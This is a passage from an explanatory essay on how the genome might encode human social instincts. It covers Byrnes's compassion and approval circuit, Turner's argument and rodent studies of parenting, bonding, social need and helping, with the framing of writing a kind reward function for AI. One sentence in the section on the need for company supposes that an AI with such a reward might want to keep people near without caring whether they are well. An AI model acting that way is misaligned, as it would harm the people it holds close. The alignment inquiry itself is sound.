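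The general layout of the cortex helps a little, since it makes some patterns likely to concern sound and others vision. But news that Xiu finds you attractive and news that Fang does are the same kind of data, and they may produce very different feelings. Learning alone doesn't explain the connection either, because a learning process needs a signal that indicates when it is right. Byrnes admits that one possible answer is to abandon the idea that the cortex starts out random, but he thinks a solution exists.

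### Turner's argument about the genome

Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Pope, drew a strong conclusion from this problem in his 2022 essay *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. He imagines developers who want an AI to value trees. They may expect it to learn a fairly human concept of a tree, but before training they can't write code that counts how many trees the AI thinks exist, because they don't know which parts of the network will represent trees. Turner thinks the same problem applies to the genome and the brain, where even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.

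He infers that the genome can't build a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death, family or cheating on a partner. The genome could build a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places. So the innate machinery is probably fairly simple, and values such as concern for other people must develop from it indirectly.

A fixed circuit could get around the obstacle if everyone's concept of a person ended up in roughly the same place, perhaps a fixed distance from the visual areas. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet blind people care about others. This is a good argument against a fixed location, but it doesn't rule out other ways of finding a concept.

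Turner first put the chance that evolution had found one at less than 4%. He raised it to about 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of a debate among biologists in the 1950s. Konrad Lorenz had called the pecking of newly hatched chicks innate, and Daniel Lehrman objected that it could be traced to movements inside the egg. Lehrman's objection is a warning against treating the word "innate" as an explanation, but it seems a weak reason to think that genes can't influence how a circuit finds a concept.

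One of several replies in the comments on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* is that evolution had circuits for controlling the body long before it had a cortex. If the cortex learns to predict the state of the body, its concepts will become linked to those older circuits. For instance, the thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that these links give the genome access to abstract concepts. He also didn't see how they would make love of one's family easier to specify.

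Another commenter suggested that the genome could pick out a concept by examples. Suppose it stored the equivalent of ten pictures of trees, x₁ to x₁₀. The mature brain could then choose the neuron

n* = argmaxₙ [aₙ(x₁) + aₙ(x₂) + … + aₙ(x₁₀)],

where aₙ(x) is the activity of neuron n in response to picture x, and argmax means the neuron with the largest total. The examples don't have to define a tree exactly, only well enough to separate the right neuron from the others. The commenter thought that even death might be specified this way, as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act.

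A critic of this idea answered that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and isn't a long sleep. People could also come to fear death simply because it would prevent everything else they want. Turner thought such schemes were possible in theory but unlikely to work in practice.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as access to a learned concept. When someone proposed that a brain could store the face it saw most often in early childhood and link that face to reward, Turner accepted that the genome could arrange this. He denied only that the circuit would have found the learned concept of "family". This distinction hardly affects the length of the program, because a rough stand-in that usually coincides with family could have much of the same effect, and a few lines of code might be enough to describe it.

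### Imprinting as a simple solution

Goslings seem to solve a small version of the problem. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling learns what a conspicuous object looks like, nearly always its mother, and then follows it. If the mother is absent, the gosling may imprint on another animal, a boot or a box.

Byrnes uses imprinting as an exercise, and warns that he hasn't read the research on it in depth. His explanation needs a crude innate detector and a learned predictor, which a short sketch can combine:

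```
if 13 <= hours_since_hatching <= 16:
    if looks_roughly_like_mother(view):
        train(mother_predictor, view, target=1)
send_reward(mother_predictor(view))
```

During the critical period, the detector responds to anything roughly suitable and trains the predictor to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. Training stops permanently when the period ends, and the predictor then responds to that object. Its output travels along a route the genome specifies, so other innate circuits can use the signal even though the genome does not encode what this gosling's mother looks like.

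The gosling's mistakes support this kind of explanation, because a detector that accepts a boot can't contain much information about geese. One of Turner's commenters describes the same method in chicks and calls it proxy matching, in which a simple innate circuit roughly identifies the target and a more precise learned circuit then takes over. The commenter extends this to jealousy: attraction would first fix attention on one person, and innate responses to smiles, gaze and touch would then help identify when that person is attracted to someone else.

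Turner objects that imprinting works on things an animal can see, so it never has to find a hidden concept. That is true of a gosling, which can see its mother, but a friend's unspoken disappointment is much harder to detect. A theory of human social rewards has to explain how a circuit could respond to something that no sense organ registers.

### Innate detectors and short-term predictors

Byrnes proposed his own solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first published in November 2024. It has four components, the first of which is a set of innate detectors. The brainstem can recognise simple patterns of shape and movement, such as a scuttling spider, though it also reacts to harmless spiders and centipedes and misses a dangerous spider that sits still. Byrnes thinks similar detectors respond to the sight, sound, touch and smell of conspecifics (other members of the same species).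 These detectors would all activate a single Steering Subsystem signal, which he labels "thinking of a conspecific".

His main evidence is that nearly all animals have innate behaviours towards their own kind, such as mating, parenting and huddling together, and so need some way to recognise them. Newborn babies provide more direct evidence in humans. When psychologists move simple patterns past them, they tend to follow a face-like arrangement further than a scrambled one. Researchers dispute whether newborns respond to faces as such or to any pattern with more detail in its upper half.

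A preference for top-heavy patterns might be enough for Byrnes's theory, because he expects the detectors to be crude. But newborns could follow a pattern with their eyes without finding it rewarding, so the newborn studies are evidence only for the detector, not the rest of the circuit. Byrnes thinks the detector is probably in or near the superior colliculus, the visual area in the brainstem, but he mentions a neighbouring area as an alternative and criticises the methods of some studies of its location. People born blind can't use a face detector, so on his theory they would have to rely on voices, touch and other cues.

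Detectors can't explain why someone gets nervous on being told that there is a spider behind them. For this, Byrnes needs short-term predictors, small learned circuits that predict an innate reaction from whatever the brain is currently representing. If c is a list of numbers that represents the current thought, a simple predictor multiplies each by a weight, w, and adds the results. After each experience, it changes its weights by

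Δw = η(y − w · c)c,

where y is the reaction that actually occurred and η is the learning rate. If a real spider makes the heart race, the predictor learns to expect a racing heart from thoughts that resemble "spider". Byrnes adds that the prediction can itself trigger the reaction, so the mere thought of a spider is enough. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend could activate the signal that normally means a person is nearby.

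*Social drives 1* explains why this generalisation has to happen before the brain calculates the reward. If only a visible spider produced an unpleasant signal, someone who closed their eyes would feel better at once and would soon learn that unseen spiders are harmless. If the idea of a nearby spider also produces the signal, they still have a reason to leave the room. Sympathy works similarly on this account, because believing that a distant friend is suffering can cause a real negative reward.

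### Controlling what the predictors learn

A predictor can easily learn the wrong association. In Byrnes's example, someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their vision. Without some safeguard, the predictor would learn to associate Taylor Swift with fright.

He proposes that the Steering Subsystem prevents this by controlling attention. When the brainstem detects the spider, it turns the eyes towards it and forces visual information into the person's current thought, which pushes out the daydream. The learning rate can also change. In his example, a predictor that uses visual information learns while the person attends to what they see. While they imagine or remember something, its learning rate drops to zero, but it can still make predictions.

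Byrnes suggests that acetylcholine, a chemical that affects attention, may be involved, but he says he doesn't know the details. Such changes are hard to notice in oneself because they may last only a fraction of a second and the brain can fill in what it missed. Introspection therefore can't confirm the proposal or easily rule it out.

### Reading another person's feelings

The final component combines the other three. In Millidge's account of empathy, a predictor trained on a person's own pain should also respond weakly to another person's pain, because the thoughts "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" overlap. Byrnes objects in *Against empathy-by-default* that learning would remove this response almost immediately, just as people who like tofu soon find out whether they also like feta.

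A small example shows how changing the learning rate η could preserve the response. Suppose the predictor has two features, "hurt" and "me", each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and weights that start at zero. If one's own injuries always produce a feeling of −1, training gives each feature a weight of −0.5. The predictor then gives −1 for "I am hurt" and −0.5 for "she is hurt". If training then also includes cases where other people are hurt and one's own body feels nothing, the weights move towards 0 for "hurt" and −1 for "me", and the response to "she is hurt" disappears. If η is zero whenever the person signal is on, that response stays at −0.5.

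Byrnes also proposes that when the person signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily sensations. The cortical areas that represent feelings then settle into whatever fits the rest of the current thought, which is about the other person. A predictor trained on one's own feelings therefore indicates how that person seems to feel. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It takes a fraction of a second, needs no effort, and can lead to cruelty as easily as to kindness.

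His example is a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor learns from what a person sees, and predicts stress when Zoe approaches because conversations with her are usually stressful. A different predictor uses the brain's representation of feelings and learns only while the person attends to their own body. It is not affected by the history of unpleasant meetings, but it responds if Zoe herself looks stressed. The Steering Subsystem can receive both pieces of information at once.

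This limits what social instincts can react to. A fixed circuit can use a signal for pain or pleasure because the genome already specifies those reactions. It couldn't use the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone. Byrnes therefore predicts that social instincts respond directly only to other people's apparent feelings, not to what those people see or think. He thinks this matches everyday experience but doesn't report an experiment that tests it.

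The mechanism also depends on the person signal being reliable. If the signal fails to come on during many thoughts about other people, the predictor will keep learning during those thoughts and may gradually stop responding to them. A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* considers a related worry, that the brain might unlearn the concepts that cause it to feel sympathetic pain, and answers that people need those concepts for other purposes. For example, a security expert who foresees that a stranger will be harmed can't forget how to foresee it without losing skills they need to earn a living.

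### The circuit as a short program

Byrnes presents his compassion and spite circuit as diagrams. The following pseudocode is a reconstruction, not his own program:

```
person = detects_person(senses) or predicts_person(thought)
if person:
    ignore(own_body_signals)
    learning_rate = 0
else:
    attend_to(own_body_signals)
    learning_rate = 0.1
feeling = predict_feeling(thought)
train(predict_feeling, own_feeling(), learning_rate)
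if person:
    bond = friend_or_enemy(thought)
    stakes = arousal()
    send_reward(bond * stakes * feeling)
```

The variable `feeling` is positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure. `bond` is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. `stakes` is the sudden increase in alertness when someone notices an important person. Byrnes says `stakes` scales the response up or down, and multiplication is one way to write this.

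Suppose a close friend is in pain. If their feeling is −0.8, your bond with them is 0.9 and the stakes are 0.7, your reward is −0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about −0.50, which is unpleasant. If you help and their feeling improves to −0.1, your reward rises to about −0.06, so you have a reason to help next time.

But if you look away and think about something else, `person` becomes false and the circuit sends no negative reward. In this example, that is slightly better than helping. Byrnes acknowledges this and says the real puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety can hold people's attention, that love and an interest in others may also help, and that people enjoy being seen as compassionate. The circuit also rewards excuses, because people can escape the unpleasant signal by deciding that the sufferer is unimportant, is actually fine, deserves it or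 isn't really a person.

If the person in pain is an enemy, with a bond of −0.6 and nothing else changed, the reward becomes positive, at about +0.34. The program needs no separate line for schadenfreude, because a negative bond reverses the sign. The part of the program that sets the bond is therefore critical for an engineer to get right, since one wrong sign would make suffering rewarding.

### How the same circuit could produce a wish for approval

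Suppose your boss looks you in the eye and seems pleased. You regard her as mildly friendly, with a bond of 0.3, but she has a lot of influence over your life, so the stakes are 0.9. If her apparent pleasure is 0.6, the reward is about 0.16. If a neighbour with the same bond seemed equally pleased, but the stakes were only 0.2, the reward would be about 0.04.

The code has no term for approval, but the boss is almost certainly thinking about you when she makes eye contact. The circuit therefore tends to fire when her pleasure concerns you. After enough of these experiences, you learn to want her to think well of you, not only to be happy. Byrnes believes that the brainstem has a detector for eye contact, but says the argument doesn't depend on it. A person who turns to face you in sunglasses, or walks up and says "hey", also gets your attention while thinking about you.

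The two rewards that matter most for kindness are therefore the same calculation in different situations. Byrnes calls it Sympathy Reward when a friend is not thinking about you and Approval Reward when the friend is. He thinks Approval Reward also explains why people often feel better after relieving someone's suffering than they did before they knew about it, because sympathy alone would mostly remove an unpleasant feeling.

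Many people who strongly want approval are not very compassionate, even though Byrnes proposes that one circuit produces both motives. He explains this by when the circuit fires. In his example, a woman called Phoebe barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact. Most of her social rewards would come when someone was thinking about her, so she would learn to seek approval more than to relieve suffering. He proposes the reverse for many autistic people, who may notice distant voices easily but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. His theory also suggests that thrill-seekers care more about status, relative to compassion, than other people do. He says he hasn't checked this prediction and doesn't consider it a strong one.

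Byrnes used to think that people want approval from those they admire. He now thinks that the importance of the interaction matters more, so approval from a boss you only mildly like can still have a strong effect. In June 2026 he added a notice to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier account of these feelings, saying that very little of it was still worth reading. Given these revisions, the present circuit may not be final.

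Other researchers attribute the desire for approval to a separate mechanism. Evolutionary psychologists at UCSB describe pride as an evolved system that motivates people to do things others will value, to advertise those things and to use the respect they earn. If they are right, a copy of the compassion circuit might not produce the full human concern for reputation. Byrnes calls it elegant that one circuit could explain so much, but accepts that there could just as well have been two, three or seven.

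### Cases that don't fit easily

Comments on *Social drives 1* point out that someone may envy a friend's success, pity an injured enemy, or feel guilty about something nobody will ever discover. The 13-line program gives the wrong answer in the first two cases and no obvious answer in the last.

Byrnes replies that envy isn't really social. Seeing a friend drink juice reminds a child who has none of what she can't have, just as an empty place in her lunch bag would. Someone can see an enemy as a friend for a second or two when their attention shifts to a different aspect of the person. Guilt can persist even when people are consciously sure that no one will find out, because they may still react as though someone could.

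Each reply is plausible, but the commenter complained that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as they talked. If the friend-or-enemy setting can reverse within a second, almost any mixture of pity and hostility will fit the theory. Byrnes said some of his answers were early guesses and that he knew he risked explaining things after the fact. The commenter suggested measuring brow and cheek muscle activity while people thought about a rival's good and bad qualities, to see whether hostility and admiration alternate. Byrnes doubted such tests would settle anything, because he could explain either result and nobody would know what the participants were actually thinking.

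A commenter on *Social drives 2* accepted that the wish for approval could make people follow rules but asked why anyone would start punishing those who break them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if others already understand it as a sign that you value honesty. Byrnes answered that punishment could develop in two stages. At first, two sisters might quarrel over whether to have pizza or sushi, each treating the other as an enemy because she makes dinner worse. Later, once everyone has learned that people get angry at things they consider bad, someone can show support for honesty by getting angry at a liar. This would explain punishment without another innate reward, but it relies on a rule for when people start treating a friend as an enemy, which Byrnes hasn't worked out.

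### Parts that the program leaves out

The largest gap in the program is in `friend_or_enemy()`. Byrnes suggests that a person shifts towards "friend" when good things happen around them, such as when they give food to someone hungry. He expects many other innate circuits to affect the setting too. His proposal also creates a feedback loop, because a friend's happiness is rewarding, which may make them seem even more of a friend. The program would need some limit to keep a small early shift towards "friend" from growing indefinitely.

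He guesses that the brain represents friend and enemy with two groups of cells that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do. Such a pair could represent a smooth range from friend to enemy and still have different effects on each side of the neutral point. As far as he knows, nobody has identified either group.

`arousal()` also stands for a complicated process. Byrnes thinks that tall people may increase alertness automatically, because they could win a fight, while a boss increases it only after you learn what a boss can do. `detects_person()` covers separate detectors for several senses, and `predict_feeling()` and `thought` depend on the entire learner. The circuit takes 13 lines for an engineer who already has these parts. A biologist would also have to count the detectors, the control of attention and the wiring that gives each predictor the right information.

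The compassion circuit is one of many social drives in Byrnes's theory. Another is a drive to feel feared, which he proposes as the source of a desire for dominance. It would respond to another person's fear or submission instead of their pleasure, so it could reuse most of the compassion circuit's code. But it might misfire when a bully threatened both you and a friend, because your friend's submission would feel rewarding. Byrnes would add a condition that switches the circuit off when you are afraid. He also expects separate circuits for play, loneliness, love, lust and an interest in other people. If these six drives took 13 lines each, they and the compassion circuit would need 91 lines, not counting any rules for friends and enemies. That is compatible with his guess of hundreds of lines for compassion and norm-following, but the number depends on how much code is inside each function.

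### Byrnes's confidence and a test of the person signal

Byrnes described the innate detectors, the short-term predictors and his division of the brain as "rock-solid" in his own mind. He felt "pretty good" about his newer ideas on how the brain controls attention and reads other people's feelings. The compassion circuit and the other specific drives were more speculative, and he called them "oversimplified at best". Other scientists are less certain about the foundations and still dispute whether the cortex starts out random.

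The abstract of the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still relies on visual detectors in the superior colliculus, learning in the amygdala, and brainstem signals that control attention and learning rates. Neuroscientists have studied each of these separately, but Byrnes's claim about how the brain combines them is untested.

The best place to start would be the "thinking of a conspecific" signal, because the rest of the circuit depends on it. Byrnes proposes that researchers find one innate detector for other members of the species, such as the face detector, then trace where its cells send their output and study each destination in turn. His best guess is that the signal comes from one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus often involved in social behaviour.

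To match the theory, the cells would have to respond to another animal through more than one sense, and to a learned cue that the animal was about to appear. A cell that responded only to faces could be just another detector. Researchers would then need to switch the cells off and see whether the animal still reacted to a companion's distress, to test whether the signal affects motivation. Even cells that passed these tests might only detect company, unless the experiment also showed that they change attention and stop the relevant predictors from learning. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which Byrnes thinks could be ready within years, would make candidate cells easier to find, but researchers would still have to check whether humans have the same cells.

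## What animal experiments show about care, attachment and helping

Neuroscientists have switched cells on and off in the medial preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus where Byrnes expects to find his person signal. This can stop a mouse from attacking pups or make it seek company. Such results favour a compact innate program if a small group of cells changes how an untrained animal treats others, but something learned or widely distributed if the effect depends on upbringing or on many parts of the brain. Most of the rodent experiments give some support to both views.

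### Parental care in mice

A virgin male mouse usually attacks pups, while a virgin female usually looks after them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) found that males still attacked pups 10 to 12 days after mating. By days 17 to 20, just before their own pups were due, they had stopped attacking and half were giving care. By days 25 to 27, all of them were giving care.

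The vomeronasal organ, in the nose, detects chemical signals from other animals. Virgin males lacking a gene that this organ needs also attacked far less, and many of them retrieved pups, groomed them and built nests. The brain of an ordinary virgin male therefore already contains circuits for care, which chemical signals from the pups normally suppress.

Wu and colleagues looked for those circuits by finding neurons that became active while mice cared for pups. Between 33% and 44% of the active cells in the medial preoptic area made galanin, a chemical messenger. They injected a virus that killed about 60% of the galanin neurons there. Only 2 of 14 males that had lost more than half of these cells cared for pups three weeks after mating, compared with 9 of 12 littermates that kept their cells. Virgin females with similar losses neglected pups, and many attacked them. Killing about 70% of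 a different type of cell in the same area had no effect on how males treated pups.

The opposite experiment used optogenetics, in which a virus makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that light from an optical fibre can switch them on. Six virgin males attacked pups in 18 of 19 trials without light, but in only 2 of 18 trials when light activated their galanin neurons. They also began to groom the pups without having been trained to do so.

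This one small group of cells has large effects, but the cells don't control parenting on their own. Activating them with light produced grooming but no other kind of care, and fathers spent less time crouching over their pups during the activation. Among 23 virgin females, the number of surviving cells had a correlation of 0.46 with the time spent on pups, so it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Mothers and fathers that lost the cells stopped giving care but didn't attack, which suggests that mating restrains aggression through a separate mechanism.

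### Separate connections for separate parts of parenting

Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, traced the wiring of the same neurons. These neurons receive signals from more than 20 brain areas and send signals to about 20. Largely separate groups of galanin neurons send signals to the different areas. They activated three of these pathways with light, mostly in groups of 9 to 13 mice, and also silenced them in virgin females.

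| Destination | Effect of activating the route | Effect of silencing it |
|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey, which helps to control movement | More grooming and sniffing of pups, and virgin males stopped attacking | Less grooming and sniffing |
| Ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons | More climbing over a barrier to reach pups | Less climbing |
| Medial amygdala, which processes chemical signals | Less fighting between males, and less interest in a male intruder among females | No effect on interactions with an intruder |

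The second route is the most relevant to reward, because it made the mice work harder to reach pups. But virgin males that climbed the barrier still attacked the pups on the other side. A drive to reach infants is therefore not enough to make an animal treat them well. A fourth group of galanin neurons connects to cells that release hormones. A rough program for the whole arrangement might be:

```
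if detects_pup(senses) and ready_to_parent():
    raise(drive_to_reach_pups)
    start(grooming)
    ignore(other_adults)
    adjust(hormones)
```

Only the second line looks like part of a reward function. The other lines control actions, attention and the state of the body, so an engineer who wanted an AI to care about children couldn't simply copy the whole circuit. The sketch also makes the neurons look more like a set of commands than they are. Kohl and colleagues found that the neurons were active when mice sniffed, groomed or retrieved pups but not when mice built nests, even though Wu and colleagues had found that killing these neurons reduced nest building. The neurons may put an animal in a parental state as well as start particular actions.

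Much of the complexity is in `ready_to_parent()`, which depends on sex, mating and hormones. Oestradiol and progesterone, two hormones of pregnancy, act on the galanin neurons, and *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* describes this action as critical for the start of parenting. Prolactin, best known for its role in milk production, stimulates the same neurons in males. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* reports that deleting the prolactin receptor from neurons in the medial preoptic area makes fathers less attentive. The genome can therefore use one circuit in both sexes and change when it operates.

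Experience can also change how animals respond to pups. Wu and colleagues note that virgin female rats find unfamiliar pups unpleasant at first but start to care for them after continuous exposure.

The medial preoptic area matters for parental care in other mammals too. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, a review, reports that damage to it stops female rats from retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, without seriously impairing movement or perception. Researchers have found similar effects in mice, sheep and marmosets. The marmoset results are especially relevant to humans because marmosets are primates. But the review also describes other areas that mothers need, including the lateral habenula, where damage disrupts retrieval and nest building.

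Another review, *Parenting*, argues that no group of neurons can by itself be necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, because behaviour comes from activity across the whole brain. It adds that every area involved in parenting also does other things. For example, *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* explains that some of the galanin neurons in the preoptic area help control sleep. The evidence on parental care therefore supports a compact innate control point, connected to a much larger system that it can't replace.

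### One gene and the faithful vole

Prairie voles, small rodents of the North American grasslands, form lasting bonds with their mates, but the closely related meadow voles don't. *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species* describes the usual test of bonding, in which a vole spends three hours in an enclosure where it can sit with its partner, with a stranger of the opposite sex, or alone. Male prairie voles prefer their partner after living together for 24 hours. The preference survives two weeks of separation but has weakened by four weeks.

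Prairie voles have many receptors for the hormone vasopressin in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward system, and meadow voles have few. In 2004, Miranda Lim of Emory University and her colleagues used a harmless virus to carry the receptor gene into the ventral pallidum of male meadow voles. According to The Vindicator's *Monogamy is based on genetic makeup, research suggests*, each male had never met a female before he spent 24 hours with one and mated with her. He then chose between her and another female, both on leashes. The treated males strongly preferred their partners, according to Emory University (2004).

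The virus added receptors to the brains of voles that could already mate, tell one female from another and learn from reward. It didn't build a circuit for attachment. Scientific American's claim that changing a single gene was enough to cure a meadow vole's "wandering eye" is fair only for the one preference measured in this test. Larry Young, one of the researchers, said that many genes probably influence lasting bonds between people.

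The natural difference between the species involves many genes too. *Comparative neurotranscriptomics reveal widespread species differences associated with bonding* found that most of the genes it examined differed in activity between prairie and meadow voles that had never mated. Bonded prairie voles also attack strangers and help raise their young, so evolution had to produce more than a preference for one partner.

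*Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles* (Vogel, Patisaul and colleagues, 2018) found that differences in how readily the voles bond were not heritable and were only weakly associated with the density of vasopressin receptors. Bonding could still be innate, because an innate circuit that all the voles shared would add nothing to heritability.

### Prairie voles without oxytocin receptors

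Oxytocin, a hormone closely related to vasopressin, seemed to be just as important. Prairie voles given oxytocin formed bonds more readily, and drugs that block its receptor prevented bonding. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested the receptor's role more directly with gene editing. They disabled the receptor gene in three ways, bred a line of voles from each, and confirmed that a substance that normally binds to the receptor no longer did.

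Voles without the receptor still bonded with their mates. Across the three lines, 106 of them and 106 normal voles took the partner test after living with a mate for a week, and both groups spent more time huddling with their partner than with a stranger. Aggression may have differed in one edited line, whose eight males didn't attack strangers significantly more than they attacked their partners.

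Voles without the receptor also spent as much time with their pups as normal parents did, but the mothers had more trouble feeding them. In one line, significantly fewer litters survived to weaning. In the two lines where Berendzen and colleagues studied parenting most closely, the surviving pups of edited mothers were lighter. Mouse mothers without the receptor release no milk, and all their pups die within a day.

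Berendzen and colleagues offer several explanations for the conflict with the earlier drug studies. The drugs may have affected receptors other than the intended one. Oxytocin can also act through a vasopressin receptor, which the edited voles still had. Or a brain that develops without oxytocin receptors may compensate in ways that an adult brain can't when a drug suddenly blocks them. The researchers found no increase in the activity of the oxytocin or vasopressin genes, but they couldn't rule out subtler compensation.

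Together, the two vole experiments are a good reason to distrust claims about a gene "for" love. Adding one receptor changed a social preference in one species, and removing a different receptor left the same preference intact in a species thought to depend on that receptor. Neither result measures the length of the program. Editing one character can change what a long program does, and deleting a whole function sometimes has no visible effect because another function does the same job.

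The oxytocin result has some bearing on how fragile innate social motives are. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that kindness appears only if many details are right, yet prairie voles formed bonds without a component that decades of research had treated as essential. The result is less reassuring for an engineer if the voles' brains compensated for the missing gene as they developed, because a reward function won't correct itself when someone leaves out a line.

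### A need for company built like hunger

One group of cells makes a hungry animal eat, and another makes it stop. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, found a similar pair of cell groups that control the need for company in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the medial preoptic area. They separated adult female mice from the sisters they lived with for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its sister. The effect stopped growing after five days, and an hour together satisfied the need that had built up by then.

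The strength of the response varied widely among six mouse strains. This suggests that genes influence how much an animal minds being alone, much as Pope supposes that inherited differences in reward affect people's tastes.

Liu and colleagues recorded from individual neurons and found one group that was active during isolation and fell silent as soon as a companion returned. A second group did the reverse. Most cells in the second group inhibit other neurons, and some of them connect directly to the first group, so a reunion can switch off the isolation signal.

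They then tested the groups with light:

- Activating the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more of it (10 mice). Mice also avoided a chamber where the light came on (8 mice), which suggests that the activity is unpleasant.
- Silencing the isolation neurons before a reunion made isolated mice less eager for company (8 mice).
- Activating the reunion neurons also reduced the eagerness of isolated mice (6 mice), and mice preferred a chamber where this happened (7 mice).
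- Silencing the reunion neurons had no clear effect (8 mice), so either the method missed many of the cells or the brain has other ways to register that it has had enough company.

The chamber tests matter because they measure whether a mouse likes or dislikes the activity of the cells, not just what the cells make it do. The reunion neurons also connect to the ventral tegmental area, and dopamine rose in a major reward area when mice were reunited. These results are among the closest that research on social behaviour has come to identifying an innate social reward.

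The same rule that described hunger, with small changes, gives a rough program:

```
repeat all day:
    if soft_touch():
        send_reward(need)
        need = max(need - fast, 0)
    else:
        need = min(need + slow, limit)
        send_penalty(need)
    seek_company(need)
```

One hour of company cancelled the effect of 120 hours alone, so if the need rose and fell at steady rates, `fast` would be about 120 times `slow`. The idea that the reward is larger when the need is greater comes from the hunger rule, and Liu and colleagues' dopamine measurements don't establish it.

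The `soft_touch()` line is based on tests of different senses in mice. Blind mice responded to isolation much as sighted ones did, and mice without a working vomeronasal organ also responded normally. When a perforated divider let mice hear and smell their sisters but not touch them, three days of separation had about the same effect as complete isolation. A drug that dulls touch made mice take longer to satisfy their need for company.

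After isolated mice had run through a cloth-lined tunnel 30 times, they were less eager to interact with another mouse. Running through a bare tunnel made no difference. The cloth quieted more than 90% of the recorded isolation neurons and excited about 35% of the reunion neurons. The innate circuit seems to use soft touch as a proxy for company, so cloth can partly satisfy it. Belrose acknowledges the same weakness in human reward signals.

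But an animal could have this drive very strongly and still not care about others. A mouse with only these eight lines would want a companion beside it but wouldn't mind if its companion were hungry or hurt. An AI with a similar reward would want people's company, which might give it a reason to keep them near but not to care whether they were well.

The drive also has separate parts, as parenting does. Stimulating the isolation neurons' connections to the lateral habenula made mice avoid the chamber but didn't make them more sociable, so the discomfort of being alone and the urge to find company involve at least partly different pathways. Stimulating the neurons' connections to the arcuate nucleus, which contains the hunger cells, reduced eating without seeming unpleasant.

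### Rats that free their companions

Helping comes closer to what people mean by kindness. *Exploring rodent prosociality* traces the research to the 1960s, when scientists watched how rodents responded to others receiving electric shocks. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* describes one such experiment, in which rats that had learned to press a lever for food held back when pressing it also shocked a rat next to them.

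In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues shut one rat in a narrow container with a door that only a rat outside could open. Free rats learned to open the door and soon did so quickly and deliberately. When a second container held chocolate, they typically opened both and shared the chocolate with the rat they had released.

A rat isn't born knowing how to open such a door, so something about the result of opening it must have rewarded the learning. This makes the experiment a better test of reward than one in which light triggers grooming, but it doesn't show which part of the result was rewarding.

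Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues later varied which rat was in the container (*Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, 2014). Rats released strangers of their own strain, as they did cagemates, but not strangers of another strain. After living with just one rat of the other strain, they released strangers of that strain too. Rats fostered from birth by another strain, without contact with their own, helped strangers of the strain that had raised them.

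Rats evidently learn which other rats to help, rather than inheriting a fixed description of them in the genome. Whether a rat helps or ignores a trapped one depends on which rats it has lived with, and it can extend its help from one companion to a whole category. Carruthers's account of kindness within human groups has a similar structure.

### Do rats want to help or to have company?

A free rat might open the door because it wants someone to play with. *Animal empathy reconsidered* treats this as a serious alternative to empathy, and Ueno, Suemitsu and colleagues (2019) also considered the question open in *Helping-Like Behaviour in Mice Towards Conspecifics Constrained Inside Tubes*. Liu and colleagues' results make this explanation more plausible because they show how strongly a rodent can want contact for its own sake.

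Apparent helping may also come from curiosity about the equipment. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributes apparent rescue to the animals' interest in the device that holds the other mouse. *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* compares how quickly trained rats open a container holding food, a cagemate or nothing, which helps to separate interest in the door from interest in the contents. Rats may have more than one motive for helping, as the title of *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* suggests.

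If rats free trapped companions because they want contact, they should lose interest when the door releases the companion into a separate enclosure. If they simply like opening doors, they should open an empty container as often as an occupied one. If they dislike another rat's distress, they should be slower to release a companion that is trapped but calm. The experiments with different strains can't distinguish concern from a desire for contact, because a rat may also prefer the company of a familiar kind of rat.

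*Animal empathy reconsidered* contrasts empathy with a "basic selfish desire for social contact". For the size of an innate reward system, though, whether a motive is selfish matters less than whether the reward depends on another animal's welfare. If a rat freed a trapped companion to relieve its own discomfort at the companion's distress, it would still be acting on an innate reward that depended on the companion's welfare. A desire for contact would not depend on the companion's welfare, because contact with a suffering companion would satisfy it just as well.

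### Mice that tend unconscious cagemates

Some newer experiments avoid part of this problem because the animal in need is unconscious. In a 2025 study in *Science*, laboratory mice investigated the mouth of an unconscious cagemate and pulled out its tongue. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* that such attention helps an anaesthetised mouse wake up, through a connection between the tongue and the brain.

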